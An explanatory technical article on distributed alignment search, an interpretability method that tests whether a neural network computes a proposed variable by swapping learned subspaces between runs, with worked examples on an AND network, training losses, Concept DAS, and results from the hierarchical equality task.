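# Distributed alignment search: finding a network's variables in learned subspaces

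## What the search looks for, and the ideas it needs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a trained neural network computes a particular intermediate quantity. A researcher proposes the quantity, such as whether the first two objects are the same, and the method searches the network's internal numbers for something that plays that role. To test a candidate, the researcher runs the network on one input, copies the candidate's contents, and inserts them while the network processes a different input. If the proposal is right, the output changes as the proposal predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the algorithm that its internal parts carry out.

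Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can account for everything it does in terms of vectors and weights. But researchers still lack a description that a person can follow and a way to check it against the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

### Activations and the residual stream

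A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in a series of steps called layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at one place while processing one input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and contributes one number to the activation.

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, every token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made central to the analysis of these models. An embedding sets the vector's starting value. Each block of the network then adds two things to it: the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and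 the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. For block $\ell$,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The final vector determines the model's prediction. Every step is an addition, so a layer's contribution remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) breaks the sum down further, deriving a separate term for each attention head and each MLP neuron.

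To edit such a network, an experimenter has to specify a site, which consists of a layer, a component of that layer, and a token position. Even a small model has many possible sites. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers at each layer.

### High-level models and alignments

The proposal under test is a high-level model, a small causal model with readable variables. Each variable has a set of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a circuit with four binary inputs. Variable $B_1$ is 1 when the first two inputs match, $B_2$ is 1 when the last two match, and the output $C$ is 1 when $B_1$ equals $B_2$. Intervening on this model means overriding a mechanism. For example,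 holding $B_2$ at 1 makes $C$ depend only on the first two inputs.

Other models solve the same task. For example, one could compute only $B_1$ and leave everything else to a single final step. It would give the same output as the circuit on every input, so ordinary testing could not distinguish the two. Their outputs would differ only after an intervention on an intermediate variable.

Carrying such an intervention over to a network requires an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable a part of the network and a function that translates the contents of that part into the variable's values. For inputs and outputs, the translation follows from how people encode the data and read off the answer. Nothing determines the translation in advance for the variables in between. As Smolensky wrote in *Proper treatment of connectionism* in 1988, hidden units are never "told" what their values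 should be, even during training. An alignment is therefore an empirical claim about where the network holds each variable.

Sometimes the claim is easy to state in terms of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand for their circuit, and in its first layer two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the inputs match, so the two neurons together encode $B_1$, and the translation is 1 if both are zero and 0 otherwise. This is called a neuron-aligned encoding because the variable has its own group of neurons.

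### One interchange intervention

The standard test of an alignment is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The original DAS paper illustrates it with a network small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND. The high-level model copies the first input into $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, then outputs "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The network, with true coded as 1 and false as 0, has two hidden neurons,

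$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. Suppose someone proposes the obvious alignment, with $V_1$ in the first neuron and $V_2$ in the second.

In this example, the base input, whose run the experimenter will edit, is (false, true). The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and the network answers "false". The source input, which supplies the new value, is (true, true). The neurons are 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true". The experimenter then runs the base input again with the first neuron forced to 0.60, its value in the source run. The sum is 1.54, still below 1.8, so the network answers "false".

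The same swap in the high-level model gives a different answer. $V_1$ takes the value "true" from the source, $V_2$ keeps the value "true" from the base, and the output is "true". This output is the counterfactual label, which the network would also have given after the swap if the alignment were correct. The alignment therefore fails, even though the network makes no mistakes on the task.

The neuron's value is taken from another run because a number chosen for convenience might not match an activation that any real input produces. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build the translation for a hidden variable from the activations that real inputs produce, so any other activation has no translation into "true" or "false", and the high-level model makes no prediction about it.

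One swap can refute an exact match, but networks trained on realistic tasks seldom match a small model exactly. Researchers therefore report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set $D$ of pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\tau\big(N_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big) = H_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\,\Big].$$

$N_{\text{swap}}(b,s)$ is the network's output on the base after the swap, $\tau$ translates that output into the high-level model's terms, and $H_{\text{swap}}(b,s)$ is the counterfactual label. The bracket is 1 if the translated output matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the experimenter swaps $k$ variables at once, each from its own source, the average runs over combinations of one base and $k$ sources. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary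 accuracy.

The AND network has four inputs and so sixteen pairs. Swapping the first neuron gives the right label for fifteen of them, an IIA of about 0.94. The only failure is the pair worked through above. In eight of the fifteen successes, however, the base's second input is false, so no change to $V_1$ could have altered the label.

### Why a variable need not have its own neurons

Copying single neurons failed in the AND network because each neuron mixes both inputs, so copying the first neuron from the source also copies some of the source's second input. The two neurons together still hold both inputs in full. The combination $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$ equals $x_1$, and a similar one gives $x_2$, so rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates the two variables. This kind of encoding is called distributed, which means that each variable is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps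 encode several variables.

Paul Smolensky set out this idea in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a founding work of the connectionist research programme. *Harmonic Grammar* (Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, 1990) restates it in a form very close to what DAS needs. In this version, meanings belong to patterns of activity, or vectors, rather than to individual units. A network represents several things at once by adding their vectors, and the step from units to meaningful patterns amounts to a "rotation of the coordinates".

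Its modern descendant is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version: if a hidden state $h$ encodes concepts $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each with a vector $c_i$, then $h = \sum_i c_i$. In a familiar example, repeated in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" roughly equals the difference between those for "king" and "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. A variable with many values may need more than one direction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) therefore divides the activation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement, which holds everything else. DAS relies on the same division when it swaps what lies in the subspace and leaves the complement unchanged.

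The assumption that networks encode variables linearly has known exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. They also wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. This gives the assumption some support, but most of the searching had used linear tools. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same, so evidence for one need not support another.

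Researchers also disagree about whether single neurons are useful units of study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai replied that the number of neurons a model needs for each token grows with model size, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family. Even if Cammarata is right, a variable may not have a few neurons dedicated to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, who also defend neurons as units of study, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

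### What DAS was built to change

Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed DAS to remove two difficulties in testing alignments with interchange interventions. The first was the size of the search. A layer of 768 neurons has $2^{768}$ subsets, around $10^{231}$, and any of them might encode a given variable. In practice, researchers tried hand-picked candidates, such as windows of neighbouring neurons, and could easily miss the best alignment. The second was the assumption that each variable occupies its own group of neurons, shared with no other variable. Under that assumption, even a complete search of the AND network would find nothing, because the correct alignment does not assign the variables to separate groups of neurons.

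Giving up the assumption also makes the search easier. DAS can rotate a subspace by a small angle, so it can use gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which networks learn, to find the subspace whose swaps best reproduce the counterfactual labels. A search over sets of neurons can't make such small changes, because each neuron is either in the set or out of it. The network's weights stay frozen throughout the search.

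### Reading information out, and showing that the network uses it

Probing, an older technique that takes less compute, also looks for variables in activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a variable's value from an activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains that information, but the network may not use it. Suppose the AND network had a third neuron that copies $x_1$ and has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe on that neuron would always predict $x_1$ correctly, but swapping the neuron's value would never change the network's output.

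Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform the task. The part must also be able to misrepresent the property, as when $B_2$ is 0 although the last two inputs match. A probe gives evidence about only the first condition. An interchange intervention gives evidence about use, because researchers change the candidate part and observe the consequences. However, they disagree about how much a successful swap proves when it pushes the network into a state it does not normally reach.

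Both probes and DAS need labels. A probe's label is the variable's value on the current input, while the label for DAS is the output that should result when that value is replaced with the variable's value on another input.

### The decisions in a DAS study

A study that follows the original recipe goes through roughly these steps.

1. Choose a task that the network already performs well. If it often fails on unedited inputs, a wrong answer after a swap is hard to interpret.
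2. Write down a high-level model of the task, and preferably some rivals that produce the same outputs by way of different variables.
3. Generate the swaps. Each example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable to exchange, and the counterfactual label. The high-level model supplies the label, so nobody has to annotate anything by hand.
4. Pick the site, or a range of sites to try in turn.
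5. Decide how many dimensions each variable gets. A later variant, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the subspace.
6. Train the subspace and measure its IIA.
7. Compare the score with those of the rival models and of the best neuron-aligned alternatives.
8. Look inside the subspace. One that appears to hold "these two objects are the same" might only store the identities of both objects side by side, with the comparison still to come in a later layer.

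## Swapping a learned subspace: the rotation and how it is trained

A distributed interchange intervention copies the contents of a linear subspace from the source run into the base run, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention copies the values of chosen neurons. The distributed version takes four steps at a given site.

1. Run the network on the base input and on the source input, and record both activations at the site, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
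2. Multiply each activation by an orthogonal matrix $R$, one whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. This rotates the axes, so every new coordinate is a weighted mix of the neurons.
3. Keep the rotated base activation, but overwrite the coordinates that belong to the variable under test with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Multiply the result by $R^{-1}$ to turn it back into neuron values, put it in place of $h_b$, and let the rest of the network run as usual.

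Everything before the site stays as it was in the base run, and every later layer works from the edited activation.

### The AND network, rotated

The AND network outputs $O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, and a positive $O$ means "true". In the previous section's failed swap, from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true), $O$ was −0.26, but the high-level model outputs "true" for that swap.

The weights of the first layer rotate the input by 20 degrees. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees therefore recovers the input:

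$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.94 & 0.34 \\ -0.34 & 0.94 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R h_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R h_s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate now holds only $x_1$. Swapping it turns the base's (0, 1) into (1, 1), and multiplying by $R^{-1}$ gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. These give $O = 0.08$, and the network's answer is "true", as the high-level model predicts.

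Copying the whole activation would also have worked here, because base and source differ only in their first input. It fails with the source (true, false), where the network then outputs "false" ($O = -0.52$), as it does for the source itself. The high-level model outputs "true", because it combines "true" from the source with "true" from the base. Swapping only the first rotated coordinate again gives (1, 1) and $O = 0.08$, which means "true", although the network outputs "false" for both the base and the source without an intervention.

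The same reasoning covers all sixteen pairs. After the swap, the activation is always the one the network would compute from the source's first input and the base's second. The network gives the correct output for all four inputs, so the IIA is 1.

### The general formula and its short form

Geiger and colleagues define the intervention for any number of sources. They split the rotated space into orthogonal subspaces $Y_0, Y_1, \dots, Y_k$. Each of $Y_1$ to $Y_k$ belongs to one high-level variable and takes its contents from that variable's own source input, while $Y_0$ keeps whatever the base run put there:

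$$h^* = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R h_b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}(R h_{s_j})\Big).$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in $Y_j$ and sets the rest to zero. Recent studies, including *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), still use this form.

For a single source there is a shorter version, which *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new tasks, writes as

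$$h^* = h_b + R_1^\top (R_1 h_s - R_1 h_b).$$

Here $R_1$ contains the $r$ rows of $R$ that span the variable's subspace. The experimenter subtracts the base from the source, keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, and adds that part to the base.

The two forms agree because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each swapped coordinate and a 0 for each of the others. With one source, the general formula becomes

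$$h^* = R^\top (I - D) R\, h_b + R^\top D R\, h_s = h_b + R^\top D R\,(h_s - h_b),$$

since $R^\top R = I$. The matrix $D$ removes every row of $R$ outside the subspace, so $R^\top D R = R_1^\top R_1$, which gives the short form. In the AND network $R_1$ is the single row (0.94, 0.34). For the first pair above, the difference between source and base is also (0.94, 0.34), and its component along $R_1$ is 1. The intervention therefore adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activation (−0.34, 0.94) and arrives at (0.60, 1.28), as before.

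The short form also saves computation because it doesn't use the rows outside the subspace. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore learns only the $r$ vectors that span the subspace.

*ReFT* uses the same formula to control a model. Its main method replaces the source term $R_1 h_s$ with a linear function of the base activation, and trains that function so that the model gives the right answers on some task. This method can't test an alignment, because the new contents of the subspace no longer come from a run in which the variable had a known value.

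### Learning the rotation

We can read the correct rotation angle for the AND network from its weights. We don't know the correct rotation for an ordinary trained network in advance, so DAS learns $R$ from examples. A training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of base and source inputs, and let the high-level model compute the counterfactual label $y^*$ for each pair.
2. Run the network on each base input, swapping the subspace that the current $R$ defines.
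3. Measure how far the network's output is from $y^*$.
4. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to $R$, and adjust $R$ slightly.

The error is normally the cross-entropy between the output distribution of the high-level model and that of the network, both after the swap. The high-level model puts all its probability on one answer, so the loss reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R(y^* \mid b, s),$$

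where $p_R(y^* \mid b, s)$ is the probability that the network gives the counterfactual label after the swap. The gradient travels back through the later layers of the network, just as in ordinary training, but their weights stay fixed and so does the high-level model. Only the rotation changes.

The loss is older than DAS. In interchange intervention training, researchers fix an alignment and use this kind of loss to train a network to follow a given causal model. For DAS, Geiger and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and trained the alignment.

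When the high-level model has two intermediate variables, some training examples swap in one variable from a single source, and others swap in both at once, each from a different source. The subspaces then have to work separately as well as together.

Researchers report IIA but train the rotation on cross-entropy, because IIA changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero between them. In the AND network, suppose the search uses a single direction for $V_1$ and starts from the first neuron's axis, where IIA is 15/16. As the direction turns toward the second neuron, IIA stays at 15/16 until about 14 degrees, then jumps to 1 and stays there until about 23 degrees. Meanwhile, the output on the one failing pair rises smoothly, from −0.26 at 0 degrees to −0.06 at 10 and 0.08 at 20. Cross-entropy depends on the output itself, so it can fall before the answer flips. But it also depends on how confident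 the network is in answers that are already right, so the rotation with the lowest loss need not have the highest IIA.

### Why the matrix is orthogonal

Geiger and colleagues keep the matrix orthogonal so that the search can rotate an activation but not stretch it. The short form uses $R_1^\top$ as an inverse, which works only if the rows of $R_1$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. Doubling the row in the AND example to (1.88, 0.68) makes the intervention add four times the intended amount. The first rotated coordinate becomes 4, though real inputs only produce 0 or 1 there, and $O$ rises from 0.08 to 3.92. A search that could lengthen its vectors might therefore lower its loss by making the swap larger instead of finding a better direction. The software generates $R$ from unconstrained numbers in a way that always yields an orthogonal matrix, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers.

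Orthogonality also keeps the variables separate, since changing the contents of one subspace doesn't affect the contents of a perpendicular one. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, a set of course notes, argues that the subspaces must be orthogonal because the causal variables are independent. This doesn't follow, because a network could store two independent variables along directions 60 degrees apart. A swap along the first variable's direction would then also pick up half of any difference in the second variable. Swapping along a direction perpendicular to the second variable's avoids this, but the edit itself then changes the second variable. No one-dimensional orthogonal swap would transfer the first variable alone. Orthogonality is therefore an assumption about how the network stores its variables, and a low IIA may mean that the assumption is wrong rather than that the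 variable is absent.

The original definition requires only that $R$ be invertible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, uses a symmetric invertible matrix instead of a rotation. The definition also allows non-linear maps, which give the search far more freedom to fit whatever it is trained to fit.

### The search finds a subspace, not a set of axes

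Suppose a learned subspace has two dimensions, and $R_1$ therefore has two rows. It is tempting to ask what each row represents, but the intervention can't answer that. It depends on $R_1$ only through the product $R_1^\top R_1$, the projector onto the subspace. Rotate the two rows within their plane, which means replacing $R_1$ with $Q R_1$ for some orthogonal $Q$, and the product is the same:

$$(Q R_1)^\top (Q R_1) = R_1^\top Q^\top Q R_1 = R_1^\top R_1 .$$

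Every swap then has the same effect, so the loss is the same too. This is because different sets of axes can span the same subspace. *Shaping the Koopman dictionary by learning on the Grassmannian* (2025) illustrates this with the horizontal plane in three-dimensional space, which can be spanned by its two coordinate axes or by its two diagonals. The projector, however, identifies a subspace uniquely, as *Maximum volume coordinates for Grassmann interpolation* (2025) explains. With several variables, the training loss can depend on which subspace belongs to which variable, but not on the axes inside each subspace.

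Two runs may therefore learn the same subspace but produce matrices that look unrelated. Comparing them requires a quantity that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model does arithmetic on cyclic concepts, uses principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, the second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. The average of their cosines is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if they coincide or one contains the other. Even random subspaces overlap a little in a high-dimensional space, so the study compares its values with those of 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces.

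The subspace itself may not be unique either. In the AND network, every direction between about 14 and 23 degrees gives perfect IIA, but only the one at 20 degrees isolates $x_1$. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) makes the general point that more than one subspace may support the required swaps.

### Random starts and the best of three

Gradient descent starts from an initial rotation, usually a random one. Geiger and colleagues say that this starting point affects which optimum the search reaches, so they trained each rotation from three random seeds and reported the best result, measured on the training data.

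Whether it is fair to report the best of three runs depends on the claim. If the claim is that some subspace supports the swap, one good run is enough, and the failed runs only show that the search is unreliable. In a comparison, reporting the best run can favour one high-level model over another, or DAS over a brute-force search with no random starts, because it raises scores more when runs vary more. Choosing the best run and scoring it on the same data biases the score further upward.

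*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in written-out addition. It chose the best of three seeds on a tuning set, froze that intervention and tested it separately on held-out problems. Accuracy was 3.1% in tuning and 1.6% on held-out problems for one version of the model, and 9.4% and 12.5% for the other. Both searches failed, which was clear even from the best seed's tuning accuracy.

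Published evidence on how much the seed matters is limited. Muratore and Mathis repeated one of their searches three times and found a spread of 0.9 percentage points either way, but their main comparison with other methods uses single runs. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained one-dimensional subspaces from three starts on a large collection of tasks and models. On a sentiment task in Pythia-160m, a small language model, one run lagged far behind the other two after a single pass through the data, so a researcher who had trained only that run would have underestimated what the subspace could do.

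### Training on something other than a single label

Cross-entropy against a single label keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 1. Training therefore still favours a stronger effect from the swap after the swap produces the right answer, even if the unedited network never assigns any label such a high probability.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the consequence at the last activation before the output, in fourteen language models and on 90 tasks. For each trained direction, they divided the swap's effect on the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer by the effect of replacing the whole input. A ratio of 1 means that the swap has the same effect as switching to the source input. With cross-entropy, the median ratio for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00. Training from the same starting points with a squared-error loss, whose target was the effect of switching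 the whole input, came within 3.0% of that target in the median case. Both losses were tested on the same networks, so the choice of loss accounts for much of the difference in effect.

Concept DAS replaces the label with a whole distribution. Yuntai Bao and colleagues introduced it in a 2026 paper, *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*. Bao (2026), in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, explains the motive with the prompt "New York is in the country of". A model might continue with "the U.S.", "the United States" or "America". If the label allows only one of them, training pushes the model toward a wording that it may not prefer. Concept DAS instead compares the network's next-token probabilities after the swap with those of the unedited source run, and trains the subspace to bring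 the two together. It measures the gap by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. Since the target is now a distribution that the network really produces, there is no reward for overshooting it. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison, Concept DAS had medians between 0.91 and 1.06.

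Concept DAS has a serious limit, which Bao learned of from reviewers. In one example, the base question is multiple-choice with options A to D, of which C is correct, and the source question has options E to H, of which F is correct. The variable under test is the position of the correct option. That position is second in the source question, so after the swap the answer to the base question should be B. But the source run gives B almost no probability, because B isn't among its options, so the source distribution is the wrong target. DAS avoids the problem by taking its label from the high-level model. Bao concludes that Concept DAS suits variables tied directly to the output, such as the answer token, and should be considered a way to steer models rather than to locate variables inside them.

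Muratore and Mathis also train on the model's own probabilities, but they avoid this difficulty. The researcher lists the possible answers in order of the variable's values, here the first to the fourth option. The method records how the frozen model divides its probability among the source's four options and assigns those four numbers to the base's options in the same order. If the model strongly favours the second option on the source, the target strongly favours B. The researcher has to supply the list and the transfer rule, but doesn't need a complete algorithm for the task or, in this example, the correct answers.

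The table below gives the IIA of both methods on the *MIB* tasks for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Values are percentages averaged over layers. The last column gives the IIA when the experimenter copies the entire activation.

| Task and variable | DAS | Concept DAS | Muratore and Mathis | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice, answer token | 95 | 89 | 94 | 61 |
| Simple multiple choice, position | 77 | 63 | 76 | 44 |
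| Science questions, answer token | 88 | 93 | 95 | 63 |
| Science questions, position | 76 | 42 | 71 | 43 |
| Two-digit addition, carry | 31 | 27 | 38 | 29 |

The Concept DAS scores largely support Bao's diagnosis. They stay high for the answer token but drop sharply for the position in science questions, where the method does no better than copying the whole activation. On the simpler questions, it still beats copying the whole activation by 19 points. The two newer columns are not strictly comparable, because Bao averages over token positions while Muratore and Mathis take the best position at each layer. Muratore and Mathis also trained on more data and for longer than the published DAS runs. With equal data and training, their method and DAS performed about equally well.

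The choice of training target matters more when the model is wrong. Gemma-2-2B answers about 80% of the science questions in the training set correctly. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the model's own probabilities, one on its top answer and one on the correct answer, then tested them on 111 held-out pairs in which the model gets the source question wrong. After the swap, the base run followed the source's wrong answer in 85.9%, 79.3% and 72.1% of pairs, respectively. The correct answer is the wrong target for finding what the model has computed in these cases, because the model has computed something else. On pairs the model gets right, scored against the correct answers, the third subspace did slightly better than the first, by 71.5% to 70.0%. The advantage of training on the model's probabilities also depends on the model having clear preferences among the listed answers. On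 RAVEL, a benchmark about the attributes of entities such as cities, the model's probabilities are more spread out, and training on them does worse than DAS.

Another option is to keep the counterfactual label and add a term to the loss. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* penalizes edited activations that differ from the ones natural inputs produce. With a small weight, this penalty brings the edited activations closer to natural ones without substantially lowering IIA.

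## From hypothesis to result on two small networks

Geiger and colleagues first ran DAS on two networks that make no mistakes on their tasks. One is a small network trained from scratch to compare objects, and the other is a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In both, the best subspace reached an IIA of 1.00. But a further test suggested that the subspace in the small network holds the result of a comparison, while the one in BERT holds two words that the network has not yet compared.

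### The equality task and three models of it

The small network receives four objects $w, x, y, z$ and has to compute

$$(w = x) = (y = z).$$

The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, it is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and False for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists use this hierarchical equality task to study relational reasoning. It has the same structure as the earlier four-input circuit, but the objects are random vectors instead of single bits.

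The network has three layers, each with four times as many neurons as an object has numbers. Geiger and colleagues used layer sizes of 16 and 32 neurons. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network answered every test question correctly, including questions about vectors that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues remark in *Causal Abstraction* that its weights give no indication of how it does this.

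The study compared three high-level models:

- Both equalities: one variable holds $w = x$, another holds $y = z$, and the final step compares them.
- Left equality: the only variable holds $w = x$, and the final step does the rest.
- First object: the only variable is a copy of $w$, and the final step does all the comparing.

All three give the right answer on every input, so only swaps can tell them apart. But the first two are compatible, because a network that computes both equalities in separate subspaces also fits the left-equality model, which leaves out the right-hand variable. Swapping $w = x$ produces the same label under either model, so only swaps of $y = z$ can test what the larger model adds.

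### Building the swaps

Geiger's tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, generates each example from one of four patterns, chosen with equal probability: (A, B, C, D), (A, A, B, B), (A, A, B, C) or (A, B, C, C). Each equality then holds half the time, and half the answers are True. Drawing all four objects independently would make both equalities false in almost every example, because two random vectors almost never match.

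Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), for which the answer is False, and the source is (D, E, F, F). The source's left pair doesn't match, so swapping in its left equality makes both equalities false, and the counterfactual label is True. Swapping in the source's first object turns the base into (D, A, B, C), where neither pair matches, so the label is also True. Because both models predict the same answer, we can't use this pair of inputs to tell them apart.

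With (D, D, E, E) as the source, the two hypotheses predict different answers. The left pair matches in both the source and the base, so swapping the left equality leaves the label False. Swapping the first object still gives (D, A, B, C), whose label is True.

If none of the source's objects appear in the base, the source's first object can't equal the base's second, so swapping in the first object always leaves the left pair unequal. Swapping in the left equality makes the pair unequal only when the source's left pair is unequal. The two labels therefore differ exactly when the source's left pair is equal, which happens half the time under the tutorial's sampling. A dataset with few such sources would give both models similar scores, whatever the network computes.

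The same sampling sets the score for failure at 0.5. An intervention that changes nothing gets half the left-equality labels right, because base and source have the same value for $w = x$ half the time. Copying only the source's final answer into the base also scores 0.5, because that answer depends on the source's right pair, while the label depends on the base's.

The two-variable model needs a mix of single and double swaps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used equal proportions of left-equality swaps, right-equality swaps and swaps of both when they repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

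A complete check is possible only if there are few objects. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues consider a version with three shapes, which has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. Random vectors can't be enumerated this way, so the DAS study sampled 640,000 swaps for training and 19,200 for testing for each high-level model.

### What the search found in the equality network

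Each search took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The table gives the IIA for each layer. Each value is the best of three runs, scored on the training swaps. A heading such as "2 of 16" means 2 dimensions per variable in a layer of 16 neurons.

| High-level model | Layer | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 2 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 16 of 32 | Brute-force search | Nearest neuron-aligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
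| Both equalities | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Both equalities | 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both equalities | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Left equality | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Left equality | 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Left equality | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
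| First object | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| First object | 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| First object | 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In layer 1, the search found subspaces for both equalities where nearly every swap produces the predicted output. It found nothing comparable for the first object in any layer. These scores come from the training examples, but that matters little because choosing an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space sets only 64 free parameters, far too few to memorize 640,000 examples. The search also did no better than chance on small untrained networks.

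The scores for the equalities fall sharply in layer 2 and are close to chance in layer 3. One explanation is that the network has by then combined the two equalities into the answer, so neither can be replaced on its own. Sutter and colleagues reproduced the drop with linear maps, but it disappeared when they allowed non-linear ones.

The last two columns show baselines that assign whole neurons to each variable. The brute-force search gives each variable a window of neighbouring neurons, with as many neurons as the subspace would have dimensions, and slides the windows along the layer to find the highest IIA. For the other baseline, Geiger and colleagues find the neuron-aligned map nearest to the learned rotation. They take the entry of the rotation matrix with the largest absolute value and pair its coordinate with its neuron. They then cross out that entry's row and column and repeat until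 every coordinate has a neuron.

For both equalities in layer 1, the nearest neuron-aligned map scores 0.73 and the brute-force search only 0.60, so the search missed better groups of neurons. It tried only groups of neighbouring neurons. Testing 32 candidates took 31 seconds, so testing every way of choosing 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds. The greedy pairing may also miss the best neuron-aligned map, so the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 only suggests how much the rotation contributes.

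Some of the scores in the table must be too low because DAS missed a better subspace. In the 16-neuron network, the search for both equalities reached 1.00 with 8 dimensions each. If a third of its swaps replaced only the left equality, its subspace for $w = x$ got at least 98% of those right. Yet a separate search for the left equality alone, also with 8 dimensions and presumably on the same network, reached only 0.90. In layer 3, the brute-force search scored 0.57 for the left equality and DAS at most 0.50, although DAS can choose any group of neurons as its subspace. Geiger and colleagues suggest ranking high-level models by IIA to see which fits the network better. That works only if the scores differ by more than the search can fall short, and the higher score for "both equalities" is not evidence against the "left equality" model.

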